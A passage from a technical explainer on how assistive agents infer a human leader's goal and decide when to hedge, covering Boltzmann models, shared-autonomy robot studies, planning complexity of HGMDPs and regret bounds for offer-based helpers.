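In the two-room corridor, the cost method gives the same answer as a Boltzmann model with β = 1. Two steps to the left are no detour for a leader going to room A, but they add four steps for a leader going to room B. The weights are exp(0) and exp(−4), which makes the belief in A about 98 per cent. The formula therefore assumes a particular level of rationality, even though it has no parameter for it, and it would be just as overconfident as the Boltzmann model about a leader who gets only two steps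 in three right.

### How soon the goal becomes clear

Sometimes no method can identify the goal early. If the leader had to walk down a side passage to reach the corridor, every step in the passage would be equally likely under both goals, and the belief should stay at 50 per cent. A program that identifies the goal by the end of the episode may still have done so too late to help much. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) reports perfect final accuracy in simulations where a program works out which agents form a team and what each team wants. Without noise, the program needed an average of 6.4 steps to do this, in runs that lasted only 7 steps.

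*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned predictor with Bayesian updating on simulated pedestrians who have 24 possible destinations. The Bayesian method uses a Boltzmann leader model and each pedestrian's record of past visits. Halfway along the path, the learned predictor identified the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time and the Bayesian method 34.8 per cent. For pedestrians who were not in the training data, the Bayesian method was more accurate, at 40.4 per cent against 36.1. Once the whole path was visible, the Bayesian method was right 93.1 per cent of the time for the original group of pedestrians, and the learned predictor 55.6 per cent.

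The simulated walkers follow nearly shortest paths, as the Boltzmann model assumes, so this test favours that model. Even so, both methods were wrong more often than right at the halfway point, when help would still have been useful.

An assistant can still plan when the leader's actions fit several goals, if it can estimate how likely each goal is. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, argue that many learned classifiers estimate this poorly because their training rewards them for putting all the probability on the correct goal, even when the path so far fits several. WoRD instead learns how people or vehicles typically move towards a given goal. For each candidate goal, it generates a path that fits the movements seen so far, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the goal's probability. Anschel and Keren report that, in tests with simulated robots, pedestrians and road vehicles, this keeps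 probability on several goals when early paths are ambiguous. They assume an observer that never intervenes, so these tests don't cover a leader who is already receiving help.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to list possible goals with probabilities, without telling it the true goal. The reward is higher when the listed goals make the observed actions likely, and a further term rewards spreading the probability out. In the corridor, after two steps to the left, putting all the probability on room A would score −1.50, while the correct split of 80 to 20 would score −1.28, the best possible. The trained model can then respond quickly, without running a planner for every goal. During training, however, a planner or another language model has to estimate how likely the actions are, so the trained model learns any mistakes in that model of the leader.

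An assistant can infer the leader's goal much more accurately from actions and instructions together than from actions alone. In a puzzle with four possible goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system gave the true goal an average probability of 0.31 when it used only the person's actions, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. The average was 0.55 with instructions alone and 0.74 with both. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, such as a request for a red key when there were three.

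### When the leader model is wrong

If the corridor assistant starts with even odds, a wrong β makes it too sure or too hesitant but doesn't change which room it considers more likely. A habit of the leader's can change that. Suppose the leader always starts by reading a noticeboard four steps to the left, on the way to room A. The leader takes these four steps whichever room is the goal, but an assistant with the two-in-three model becomes 94 per cent sure of room A after seeing them.

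Learning from experience doesn't fix this. On trips to room B, the leader passes each of those spots twice, once going left and once coming back, so the assistant learns that a leader who wants B goes left there half the time, while one who wants A always does. Each of the four steps therefore still doubles the odds on A, and the assistant's belief in A again reaches 94 per cent. The assistant can learn that the first four steps are uninformative only if the state includes whether the leader has read the noticeboard.

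Real people do have such habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested a Boltzmann model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The model predicted their next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens, even though the goal was known. It assumes that each departure from the best action is independent of the others, but players repeated the same inefficient moves.

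Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions. Each policy starts with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward), and every observed action shifts the probabilities towards policies that would have produced it. If a person has taken the longer road to work four days running, the method predicts that they will probably take it on the fifth. Unlike Fern and colleagues' separate tallies, it can use a habit seen in one state to predict behaviour in another. It predicted the players' behaviour nearly as well as a model trained on much more human data.

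The difference also appeared in assistance. Programs trained to cooperate with a Boltzmann partner tended to do badly when paired with a simulated player based on human data, and programs trained with the new model did better in all three kitchens. This is only indirect evidence about goal inference, because the partner was simulated and the goal was never hidden. But as Laidlaw and Dragan argue, a model that can't explain people's behavior when their objective is known is a poor tool for inferring a hidden objective.

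An error in the assistant's model of the leader can make it infer the wrong goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) analyses this effect in the related problem of inferring a person's reward function. In the worst case, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions observed, which is unlikely in practice. If the probabilities of actions change smoothly enough with the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

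They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 harms inference far more than the person's biases do. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further off, and inference under the Boltzmann model assigns the two rewards nearly the same value. This is compatible with the more reassuring result above, because β = 10 describes an almost faultless person, which is badly wrong for someone with a strong bias. Together, the results suggest that a roughly correct leader model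 is good enough, but that the Boltzmann model is sometimes not even roughly correct.

Inferring the goal also helps less when the actor makes random mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested their assistant with an actor who made a random move with some probability, while the assistant still assumed the actor was efficient. With no random moves, the actor needed 40.8 steps on average, compared with 44.4 when the assistant never updated its belief about the goal. With random moves half the time, the averages were 76.2 and 78.3, while an actor without help needed 143.8. The assistant still saved many steps, but very little of that saving came from inferring the goal. The paper describes its method as the best at every noise level, although at 40 per cent another method, which commits to one goal early, did slightly better.

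A wrong inference can also keep the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated an assistant that moves heavy blocks out of a person's way while inferring where the person wants to go. In some runs it put a block on the true destination. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more and never recovered. These runs failed because the list of possible goals was long or incomplete, but a bad leader model could also make an assistant overconfident and get it stuck in the same way.

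## Why the assistant hedges between opposing goals

After estimating how likely each goal is, an assistant still has to choose an action. Even if it is 60 per cent sure that the leader wants room A, it has to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do, and whether it could do something useful for both rooms instead.

### One decision, three jobs

In a new example with a single decision, the leader is on the way to room A or room B, and the assistant has time for one job before the leader arrives. It can prepare either room by moving the leader's tools there, or it can clear boxes out of the corridor that leads to both. Compared with doing nothing, preparing the right room has a reward of +8, and preparing the wrong one has a reward of −8 because the leader has to fetch the tools. Clearing the corridor has a reward of +3 whichever room the leader wants.

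A and B are opposing goals here, since the most helpful action for one does harm if the leader wants the other. If p is the assistant's belief in A, the expected rewards are:

Prepare A: 8p − 8(1 − p) = 16p − 8

Prepare B: 8(1 − p) − 8p = 8 − 16p

Clear the corridor: 3

Preparing A beats clearing the corridor when 16p − 8 is greater than 3, which means that p, the assistant's belief in A, is above 11/16, or about 69 per cent. Preparing B is best when p is below 5/16, or about 31 per cent. Between these values, the assistant should hedge by clearing the corridor, which is not the best action for either goal but has the highest expected reward across both.

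At p = 0.6, four ways of choosing give very different results:

| Way of choosing | What the assistant does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle assistant, which knows the goal | Prepares the right room | 8 |
| Highest expected reward | Clears the corridor | 3 |
| Help with the likelier goal | Prepares A | 1.6 |
| Sample a goal from the belief | Prepares A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.32 |

Sampling does worst because the assistant's random choice is independent of what the leader wants. The assistant prepares the right room only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), slightly more often than if it tossed a coin.

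The oracle's lead over the best real assistant is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the value of knowing the goal. An assistant that could ask or wait should therefore give up no more than 5 to learn the goal. The value stays at 5 for every belief in the hedging range, then falls as the assistant becomes more certain. A good compromise, such as clearing the boxes, makes this information less valuable. Without the boxes, knowing the goal would be worth 6.4 at p = 0.6 and 8 at even odds.

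The leader who steps towards the chosen room two times in three took the assistant's belief from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5 with two steps to the left. Suppose the assistant has to make its one choice at one of those moments:

| Belief in A | Prepare A | Prepare B | Clear the corridor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Clear the corridor |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 3 | Clear the corridor |
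| 4/5 | 4.8 | −4.8 | 3 | Prepare A |

The first step is good evidence for room A, but not enough to change what the assistant should do. After the second step, the assistant should stop hedging and commit to a room.

### When hedging disappears

Without the boxes in the corridor, the only alternative to preparing a room is a noop, with a reward of 0. Preparing A has a positive expected reward when p is above 1/2, and preparing B does when p is below 1/2. The assistant therefore commits to a room at every belief except exactly 1/2, where all three options are worth 0. At 51 per cent, it moves the tools to room A for an expected reward of 0.16. It is just as uncertain as it would be with the boxes, but it has no worthwhile compromise.

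The assistant hedges again if the penalty for a mistake is larger. If preparing the wrong room has a reward of −20 instead of −8, preparing A is worth 28p − 20, which is positive only when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Between 2/7 and 5/7 the best action is the noop, which is then a hedge too, and the assistant would still choose it after the leader's first step to the left. If the boxes are also back in the corridor, the assistant would need to be 82 per cent sure before preparing a room, so even two steps to the left would not be enough.

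All these thresholds come from one formula. If a right guess gains G, a wrong guess loses L and the compromise is worth c under either goal, the assistant should commit to a goal when its probability is above

(L + c) / (G + L)

The compromise is the best choice at some beliefs only if its value c exceeds (G − L)/2, the average result of guessing at even odds. If a correct guess gains 8 and a wrong one loses 20, that average is −6, so even a compromise that slightly harmed the leader could be the best choice.

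The assistant does not need to dislike risk to hedge. Over a thousand decisions at p = 0.6, clearing the corridor would bring a total reward of 3,000, and preparing A would bring about 1,600. An assistant that cared only about the worst outcome, which the 2014 definition of an HGMDP also allows, would clear the corridor even when it was 99 per cent sure of room A, for a reward of 3 instead of an expected 7.84.

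Whether a compromise exists can also depend on the current positions of the assistant and the possible goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the 2017 paper by Shervin Javdani and four colleagues, illustrates this with a robot hand and two objects. If the hand is directly between the objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other. If it is further back, moving forward brings it closer to both, so the robot can help even when the objects are equally likely to be the goal.

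### Waiting until one goal is likely enough

Many assistants instead follow the predict-then-act rule and give no help until their confidence in one goal passes a fixed threshold. Some robots take over completely at that point. Others blend their own movement with the person's and contribute more as they become more confident.

With a threshold of 80 per cent, such an assistant would do nothing at a belief of 1/2 or 2/3 in the original example, and would prepare room A at 4/5. Its expected rewards would be 0, 0 and 4.8, compared with 3, 3 and 4.8 for an assistant that chooses by expected reward. It misses the chance to clear the corridor while the goal is still uncertain.

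If the only alternative is a noop and a wrong preparation carries a penalty of 20, a threshold of 5/7 gives the same choices as the expected-reward calculation. But the right threshold changes with the stakes and the available actions, and a designer usually sets it once. If it is too low, the assistant may start helping with the wrong goal and then have to change course. Zhang and colleagues describe this danger in their test of a helper that watches someone bring two coloured blocks together and has to work out which two.

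*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* is a recent example of a threshold design. The person has full control of the robot arm until the robot's belief in one goal exceeds 0.8. The robot then contributes a tenth of the movement, which the person can easily override. The robot gives no help if the person's input points away from what every listed goal would require. In the formula, such light help lowers L, the loss from a wrong guess, but presumably lowers G too.

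In the paper's study, 11 of 12 participants preferred this system to the three alternatives. With it, they finished tasks about as often and as quickly as they did without help, but spent less time using the joystick. One of the alternatives, CASPER, settles on a single goal and carries out the whole action itself. Users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." The two systems also differed in how accurately they inferred the goal, so the lighter help may not explain the whole difference. None of the alternatives averaged over the possible goals.

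Other designs choose between acting on the most likely goal and asking a question. In *MIGU* (2026), a robot that receives an ambiguous instruction calculates the value of acting immediately by multiplying the probability of the most likely interpretation by the reward for success. It compares this with the value of asking about, for example, the object's colour or position. The formula gives a wrong action no reward but also no penalty, so it would need another term for a robot that could break something.

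### Three studies with people

Javdani and colleagues compared averaging over goals with committing to one in three experiments with people. Their robot calculates how much effort would remain under each possible goal after a given movement, then averages the results, weighted by how likely it believes each goal to be. This shortcut, called QMDP, treats the goal as if it would become known after one step. Because the robot averages over goals, it can start helping at once. In the first two experiments, it was compared mainly with a blending method that waited until it was confident in a single goal.

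In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With the averaging method, they were faster and moved the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (averaging), the mean preference was 2.9, although with so few people the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One user acknowledged getting a little faster with the averaging method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

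The paper's recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who preferred averaging let the robot do most of the work and made only small corrections. People who preferred blending often pushed against the averaging robot, which was apparently trying to reach the object differently from how they intended. This could annoy them even when the robot had the right goal.

In the second, harder experiment, 23 people used a joystick to position a fork over one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, averaging and full autonomy.

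With averaging, people took a mean of 18.5 seconds, less time than blending took to reach the confidence it needed to start helping. People using blending were not significantly faster or more successful than people with no help. Averaging also had a higher success rate than blending, though the difference was barely significant, and this time people liked it more and ranked it higher. They still felt less in control than with blending.

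The fork's starting angle explains much of the change. The fork had to point downwards for every bite, and turning it was tedious. As with clearing the corridor, the averaging robot could do this before it knew which bite the person wanted. Users of the blending method had usually turned the fork themselves before the robot began to help. In the first experiment, the arm needed little turning, and blending could do it near the end, when the goal was clear. Averaging over goals therefore seems most valuable when the work common to all the goals comes early.

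Full autonomy was faster still, but the robot chose the bite itself. One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." On average, people ranked direct control above both full autonomy and blending, although not significantly. Time and joystick movement don't capture everything a person wants from an assistant. If being in control matters to the leader, the reward function should include it, which may change the best action.

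In the third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The two could not conveniently work on one box at once, so the robot had to predict which box the person would choose and go to another. The averaging robot kept adjusting its movements as its belief changed. A second version waited until it was 50 per cent confident and then stamped a box without watching for changes, and a third stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

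| Measure | Averaging | Commit at 50% | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Trials in which a collision occurred, out of 26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Average time the person spent idle | 0.46 s | not reported | 1.62 s |

Averaging prevented collisions, but it was the slowest method. Javdani and colleagues attribute the slowness to the robot's movement, because a robot that has committed to a box can use a better-optimized path. People gave lower ratings after trials with a collision. Once the analysis accounted for collisions, the method made no significant difference to the ratings.

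These experiments are good evidence that help can start before the goal is clear, but weaker evidence about the decision rule alone, because the blending method based its confidence on the distance to the nearest object. Its confidence could not rise until the arm was close, however clearly the person was steering towards one object. A method that applied its threshold to the calculated probability of each goal might have started helping sooner, but it would still have left the person to turn the fork whenever the bites were about equally likely.

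### Averaging rewards or sampling a goal

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two versions of their assistant, CLIPS, that inferred the leader's goal in the same way and differed only in how they used the result. One chose each action to minimize the expected cost across the possible goals. The other sampled one goal from its belief and followed the best plan for it. They tested both versions in the puzzle with keys, doors and four gems, and in a simulated home, where the jobs included setting a table and fetching ingredients.

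In the main comparison, the assistant stopped updating its belief after seeing the person's first actions and instructions, so it had to act on whatever uncertainty was left. The results below are average plan lengths, where lower is better, scaled so that the averaging version of the full system is 1.00 in each setting.

| Evidence about the goal | Puzzle, averaging | Puzzle, sampling | Home, averaging | Home, sampling |
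|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Instructions only | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.61 |

Averaging did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the puzzle where actions were the only evidence and the assistant's belief was little better than a guess. The difference there is well within the margin of error, but it makes sense that averaging has little advantage when the probabilities contain almost no information. Letting the averaging assistant keep updating its belief made a much bigger difference in that case, reducing the figure from 1.68 to 1.15.

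One puzzle shows what sampling misses. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two, Door 2 and Door 3. The person most likely wants the blue gem, but the green gem is also plausible. Door 2 gives the most efficient route to the blue gem, but opening it makes the green gem unreachable because each key works only once. Door 3 leads to both gems.

The averaging assistant opens door 3. The sampling assistant opens door 2 in 66 per cent of cases, because that is the best plan for the blue gem alone. An assistant that always helped with the most likely goal would open door 2 every time. Unlike the compromise in the payoff example, which was a separate job, opening door 3 is a slightly less efficient way of doing the same job. It is valuable because it leaves the person able to reach either gem.

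Averaging has its own weakness, which appeared in the one puzzle where the full system inferred the wrong goal. The person's inefficient actions made a different goal look more likely. The averaging assistant then confidently took the wrong actions, while the sampling assistant sometimes helped because it picked the true goal by chance.

In the payoff example, suppose the assistant assigns 80 per cent probability to the leader wanting room A, but the leader wants room B. The averaging assistant prepares A and gets −8. A sampling assistant prepares B one time in five, so it averages −4.8. This is a weak argument for sampling, because if the 80 per cent belief is accurate, sampling has an expected reward of 2.88, compared with 4.8 for always preparing A. Sampling does better only if B is the more probable room, and an assistant that could tell this would do better still by correcting its belief.

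The assistant can also favour the right goal too strongly and stop hedging too soon. After one step to the left, an assistant that overrates the leader might put the probability of room A at 90 per cent when it is really two in three. It would then prepare room A, for a true expected reward of 2.67, although clearing the corridor would bring 3. That loss is small, but if preparing the wrong room gives a reward of −20, the true expected reward falls to −1.33 and the loss is more than 4. Hedging does not protect against a bad leader model, because the assistant uses that model to decide whether to hedge.

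In the CLIPS tests, the person receiving help was simulated and usually followed a sensible plan towards the true goal. The researchers also asked 100 people which keys or doors the robot should choose in the puzzles. The participants' answers had a correlation of 0.96 with each of the two versions of the full system, so these judgements don't favour either rule.

### Newer systems that help less when uncertain

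Several shared-control systems from 2025 and 2026 adjust the amount of help continuously instead of using a threshold. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), the robot helps very little when it is far from both obstacles and possible goals, and more when it is about to hit something or reach the predicted goal. Farhadi and colleagues' system uses the full belief to set the robot's share of control. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises.

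Farhadi and colleagues' result is about help that is specific to a goal, so it need not conflict with the corridor, where the assistant should do something useful even when the goals are equally likely. They assume that a little more help gains more under the true goal than on average across all the goals, which is reasonable if the robot is steering towards one particular target. If the same movement helps equally under every goal, the two gains are equal, and the formula no longer gives any reason to help less when the assistant is uncertain.

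In the study, 12 people steered a cursor to targets past obstacles. The program's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the target became clear. People reached the target 98.3 per cent of the time, in an average of 3.30 seconds. When they set the amount of help themselves, they reached it 86.8 per cent of the time, in an average of 4.5 seconds. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the program's belief about the goal with equal probabilities for all goals, and the average time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. This is evidence that using the belief helped, but it doesn't show how much worse the program would have done if it had considered only the most likely goal.

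Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, combine averaging over goals with a limit on help. Their robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, scaled so that H is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It then looks for a position x that minimizes

H × (squared distance from x to where the person is steering) + (1 − H) × (average squared distance from x to the goals, weighted by the belief)

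With the settings in their experiment, and ignoring obstacles and speed limits, the best position is a weighted average of the point where the person is steering, with weight H, and the average position of the goals, with weight 1 − H. For two goals, a belief of 1/2 gives the goals no weight, a belief of 2/3 gives them about 8 per cent, and a belief of 4/5 gives them about 28 per cent.

With squared distances, the robot aims for a point between the goals, which is not always a good compromise. If two objects are far apart, a gripper halfway between them can pick up neither. The reward function has to reflect this, because averaging finds the best action only for the rewards specified. A robot whose reward depended on grasping something would have less reason to move to the midpoint, unless stopping there shortened the rest of the journey.

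Twenty people used the system to pick three items out of a container in a set order. Genua and colleagues report that it cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61 per cent, and the person's control input by at least 60 per cent, compared with two methods that based the amount of help on distances. Their system also tracked where people were looking, so better inference may account for much of the improvement. Unlike the CLIPS comparison, the study did not test the same inference with a different decision rule.

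With this formula, the robot also misses the earliest opportunities to help. If all the goals are equally likely, it follows the person, even when one movement would bring it closer to every goal. In the feeding experiment, people found help with the fork most useful at this stage.

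## How hard exact planning is, and what simple helpers can guarantee

Choosing between preparing a room and clearing the corridor took a few lines of arithmetic because the assistant had only one decision to make. In a longer episode, each decision can depend on everything the leader has done so far. If the leader makes 40 moves and has two options each time, there are about a trillion possible histories, and a complete plan has to cover all of them. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli found that the special structure of an HGMDP does not remove this difficulty in general, but that for one common kind of help a very simple rule comes close to the best possible result.

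### What PSPACE-complete means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes far longer. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe the three classes are different.

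A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and a computer can quickly translate every other PSPACE problem into it. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, which is why few people expect to find one. The standard example is deciding whether a statement of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄..." is true. This is like deciding whether a player can force a win in a game, because the player needs a reply to everything the opponent might have done so far.

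The yes-or-no form of the planning problem is to decide, given an HGMDP, a horizon and a target, whether any assistant policy has an expected total reward that reaches the target. If the goal is known, this is an ordinary MDP problem and is in P. For POMDPs in general, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete. Fern and Tadepalli proved that it is just as hard for HGMDPs, even if every action has only one possible result.

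### Turning a formula into a leader

The proof translates a logical formula into an assistance problem. A small example is the formula "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)", where each bracketed part is a clause. This formula is true because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁.

In the assistance problem, each clause is a possible goal, and the leader secretly picks one at random. The leader sets x₁ by tossing a coin. The assistant sees the result and sets x₂. The reward is 1 if the leader's clause is true and 0 otherwise. If the assistant always sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁, both clauses are true, so the reward is always 1.

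Now suppose the assistant has to set x₂ before the leader tosses the coin. Whatever it chooses, one clause is already true and the other depends on the coin, so the best expected reward is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. The corresponding formula, "there is an x₂ such that for every x₁...", is false. With longer formulas too, the assistant can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true for every sequence of coin tosses, which is what it means for the formula to be true. A fast planner could therefore quickly decide whether such formulas are true.

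The visible state in this construction includes whether the leader's clause is true yet, but this doesn't help the assistant. Once the clause is true, there is nothing left to do, and until then the assistant has to plan for every clause that is still false.

Requiring deterministic dynamics restricts an HGMDP less than it sounds, because the leader's random choices can still make what happens next unpredictable. If the state and goal also determined the leader's actions, only the starting conditions would be random. The HGMDP would then be a deterministic POMDP, for which planning is only NP-complete, according to the survey of known results in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026).

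According to Bovy and colleagues, the 1987 proof also starts with a random choice of one clause, which the agent cannot see. A single hidden fact that never changes was therefore already enough to make POMDPs hard, so it is less surprising that planning is no easier when the leader's goal stays fixed for the whole episode.

In these hard cases, which Fern and colleagues call "quite pathological", the leader acts at random with the same probabilities under every goal, so its actions reveal practically nothing until it is too late to use the information. This is unlike ordinary assistance, where a person looking for a folder does not click at random until the last moment. The theorem makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every HGMDP, but it does not establish how hard a typical one is.

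Planning for the worst-case goal is no easier than planning for the average over goals. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study an agent placed in one of several possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. They prove that finding the best worst-case reward is PSPACE-complete, even if a small error is acceptable. Bovy and colleagues report that this remains true when the agent can see everything except which environment it is in.

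The best worst-case policy may also have to be random. Suppose preparing the right room gains 8, preparing the wrong one loses 2, and the only other option is a noop. Always preparing the same room risks losing 2, and a noop guarantees 0, but choosing a room by coin toss gives an expected reward of 3 whichever room the leader wants. Brice and colleagues show that the assistant never needs to mix more fixed policies than there are environments, two in this example.

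A fixed hidden part does make some other problems easier. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, study whether an agent can meet a long-run requirement with probability 1 in every possible environment. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete for a broad class of requirements, whereas for POMDPs in general no algorithm can decide every case.

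### A model of harmless help

Fern and Tadepalli identified three difficulties in general HGMDPs. A leader without help may behave so badly that its actions reveal little about its goal, it may ignore useful help, and the assistant may leave it worse off than having no assistant. They then defined a helper action MDP, or HAMDP, which removes all three difficulties.

In a HAMDP, the assistant has one helper action for each action the leader can take, and each helper action works like an offer. For every state and goal, there is a set of acceptable actions, which the leader would consider good even without help. If the assistant offers an acceptable action, the leader takes it and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, the leader takes one of its acceptable actions without a bonus. The next state depends on the leader's action, not the assistant's offer, so a rejected offer does no damage.

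There are no other rewards. We assume that the leader has already allowed for the effort of walking or clicking in deciding which actions are acceptable. The leader accepts every offer from an oracle assistant, so regret is the number of rejected offers.

The doorman and a program that suggests shortcuts to folders both fit this model. Fern and Tadepalli also mention auto-complete and Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", although the paperclip's reputation suggests that unwanted offers are not always harmless. The corridor with the latch does not fit, because opening one door locks the other.

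Even with these restrictions, exact planning is PSPACE-complete. In the proof, the coin tosses now come from randomness in the world. The leader follows every suggestion until the last, which it accepts only if its clause is true. Any assistant therefore gets every bonus in these cases except perhaps the last. The hard part is working out whether it can guarantee that bonus, and an assistant that doesn't try loses very little.

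### A bound on rejected offers

Fern and colleagues call their simple rule the coarsened posterior heuristic. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that could have produced everything it has seen. It then makes the offer that is acceptable under the largest share of those goals, weighted by their original probabilities. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximizes

I_G(C ∩ G(s, a))

where C is the set of goals still possible, G(s, a) is the set of goals for which a is acceptable in state s, and I_G of a set is the total prior probability of its members. The rule is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next offer.

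To see how well the assistant does, let M be the total prior probability of the goals still possible. M starts at 1. Suppose the assistant offers an action that is acceptable for goals with total probability m, and the leader rejects it and does something else.

1. The leader would have accepted the offer under any of those goals, so they are now impossible. The goals that remain have a total probability of at most M − m.
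2. The action the leader took must be acceptable for every goal that remains. The assistant chose the offer with the most support, so this other action had support of at most m. The goals that remain therefore also have a total of at most m.
3. M − m and m add up to M, so they cannot both be more than half of M. Each rejection therefore removes at least half of the probability on the list.
4. After n rejections, at most 1/2ⁿ is left. The true goal is always on the list, so its own prior probability p(g) is no more than 1/2ⁿ. This means that n is at most log₂(1/p(g)).
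5. Averaging this limit over the goals gives Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)), which is the entropy of the goal distribution, measured in bits.

Accepted offers can also shorten the list, but they never put anything back on it, so they don't weaken the argument.

With eight equally likely goals, M can fall only from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the leader rejects at most three offers. In an episode of 20 turns, it accepts at least 17. If the goals have different probabilities, so do their limits. Here are four folders with priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

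| Folder | True prior | Most rejections, planning with the true priors | Most rejections, planning with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Average, weighted by the true priors | | 1.75 | 2 |

Treating the folders as equally likely raises the bound on expected regret from 1.75 to 2, but lowers the worst case from 3 to 2. Planning with a prior q when the true distribution is p adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(g) log₂(p(g)/q(g)), to the bound on expected regret. For equal probabilities, this adds 0.25. A confidently wrong prior is worse than an equal one. If the assistant had the four probabilities in reverse order, the bound would be about 2.63, and if it gave the true goal zero probability, there would be no bound.

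The figure 1.75 is also the average number of questions the assistant would need to identify the folder by asking "Is it folder 1?", then "Is it folder 2?", and so on. Each rejection helps the assistant at least as much as one answer would. Fern and Tadepalli find their bound satisfying because even the most efficient way of communicating the goal would have to convey as much information.

The coarsened rule ignores some evidence, which makes the proof possible. If the leader has two equally good routes and takes one, Bayes' rule multiplies the true goal's weight by 1/2 before rescaling. The proof's fourth step would then fail, because it relies on the true goal keeping its full prior weight. The coarsened rule can also be applied without knowing how often the leader picks each acceptable action.

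With equal priors, the limit on rejections grows very slowly with the number of goals. With a thousand folders, the assistant gets at most nine rejections. This is a strong guarantee over a long episode, but it adds nothing if each folder is only five clicks away, because no assistant could then get more than five rejections.

### Has the gap been closed?

Fern and Tadepalli also proved that no assistant can do much better in general. In one example, eight equally likely files sit at the bottom of a folder tree that splits in two at every level. At each of the three clicks, the leader is equally likely to go left or right, so every assistant has half its offers rejected on average, for an expected regret of 1.5. With |G| goals arranged like this, the expected regret is log₂|G|/2, half the upper bound of log₂|G|. In 2014, Fern and colleagues still described this gap as an open problem.

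No later paper appears to have closed it, but a known inequality does so for leaders with only one acceptable action in each state. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* gives a result due to Hellman and Raviv: someone who guesses the most likely possibility is wrong with a probability of at most half the entropy. Each offer is a guess about the leader's next action, so the expected number of rejections on each turn is at most half the entropy of that action, given the history. Added up over the episode, these entropies cannot exceed the entropy of the goal, because the leader's actions cannot reveal more about the goal than there is to know. Expected regret is therefore at most half the entropy of the goal distribution, which is exactly 1.5 for the eight files. (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues had earlier used information gain to bound the mistakes of a Bayesian learner.)

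The argument extends to leaders with several acceptable actions if the assistant uses its full belief instead of the coarsened one. Let p be the probability that the leader accepts the best offer. Acceptance leaves only goals that had a total probability of p. Rejection leaves goals that had at most p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, for the reasons given in the first two steps of the proof. The expected information gained is therefore at least

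p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/min(p, 1 − p))

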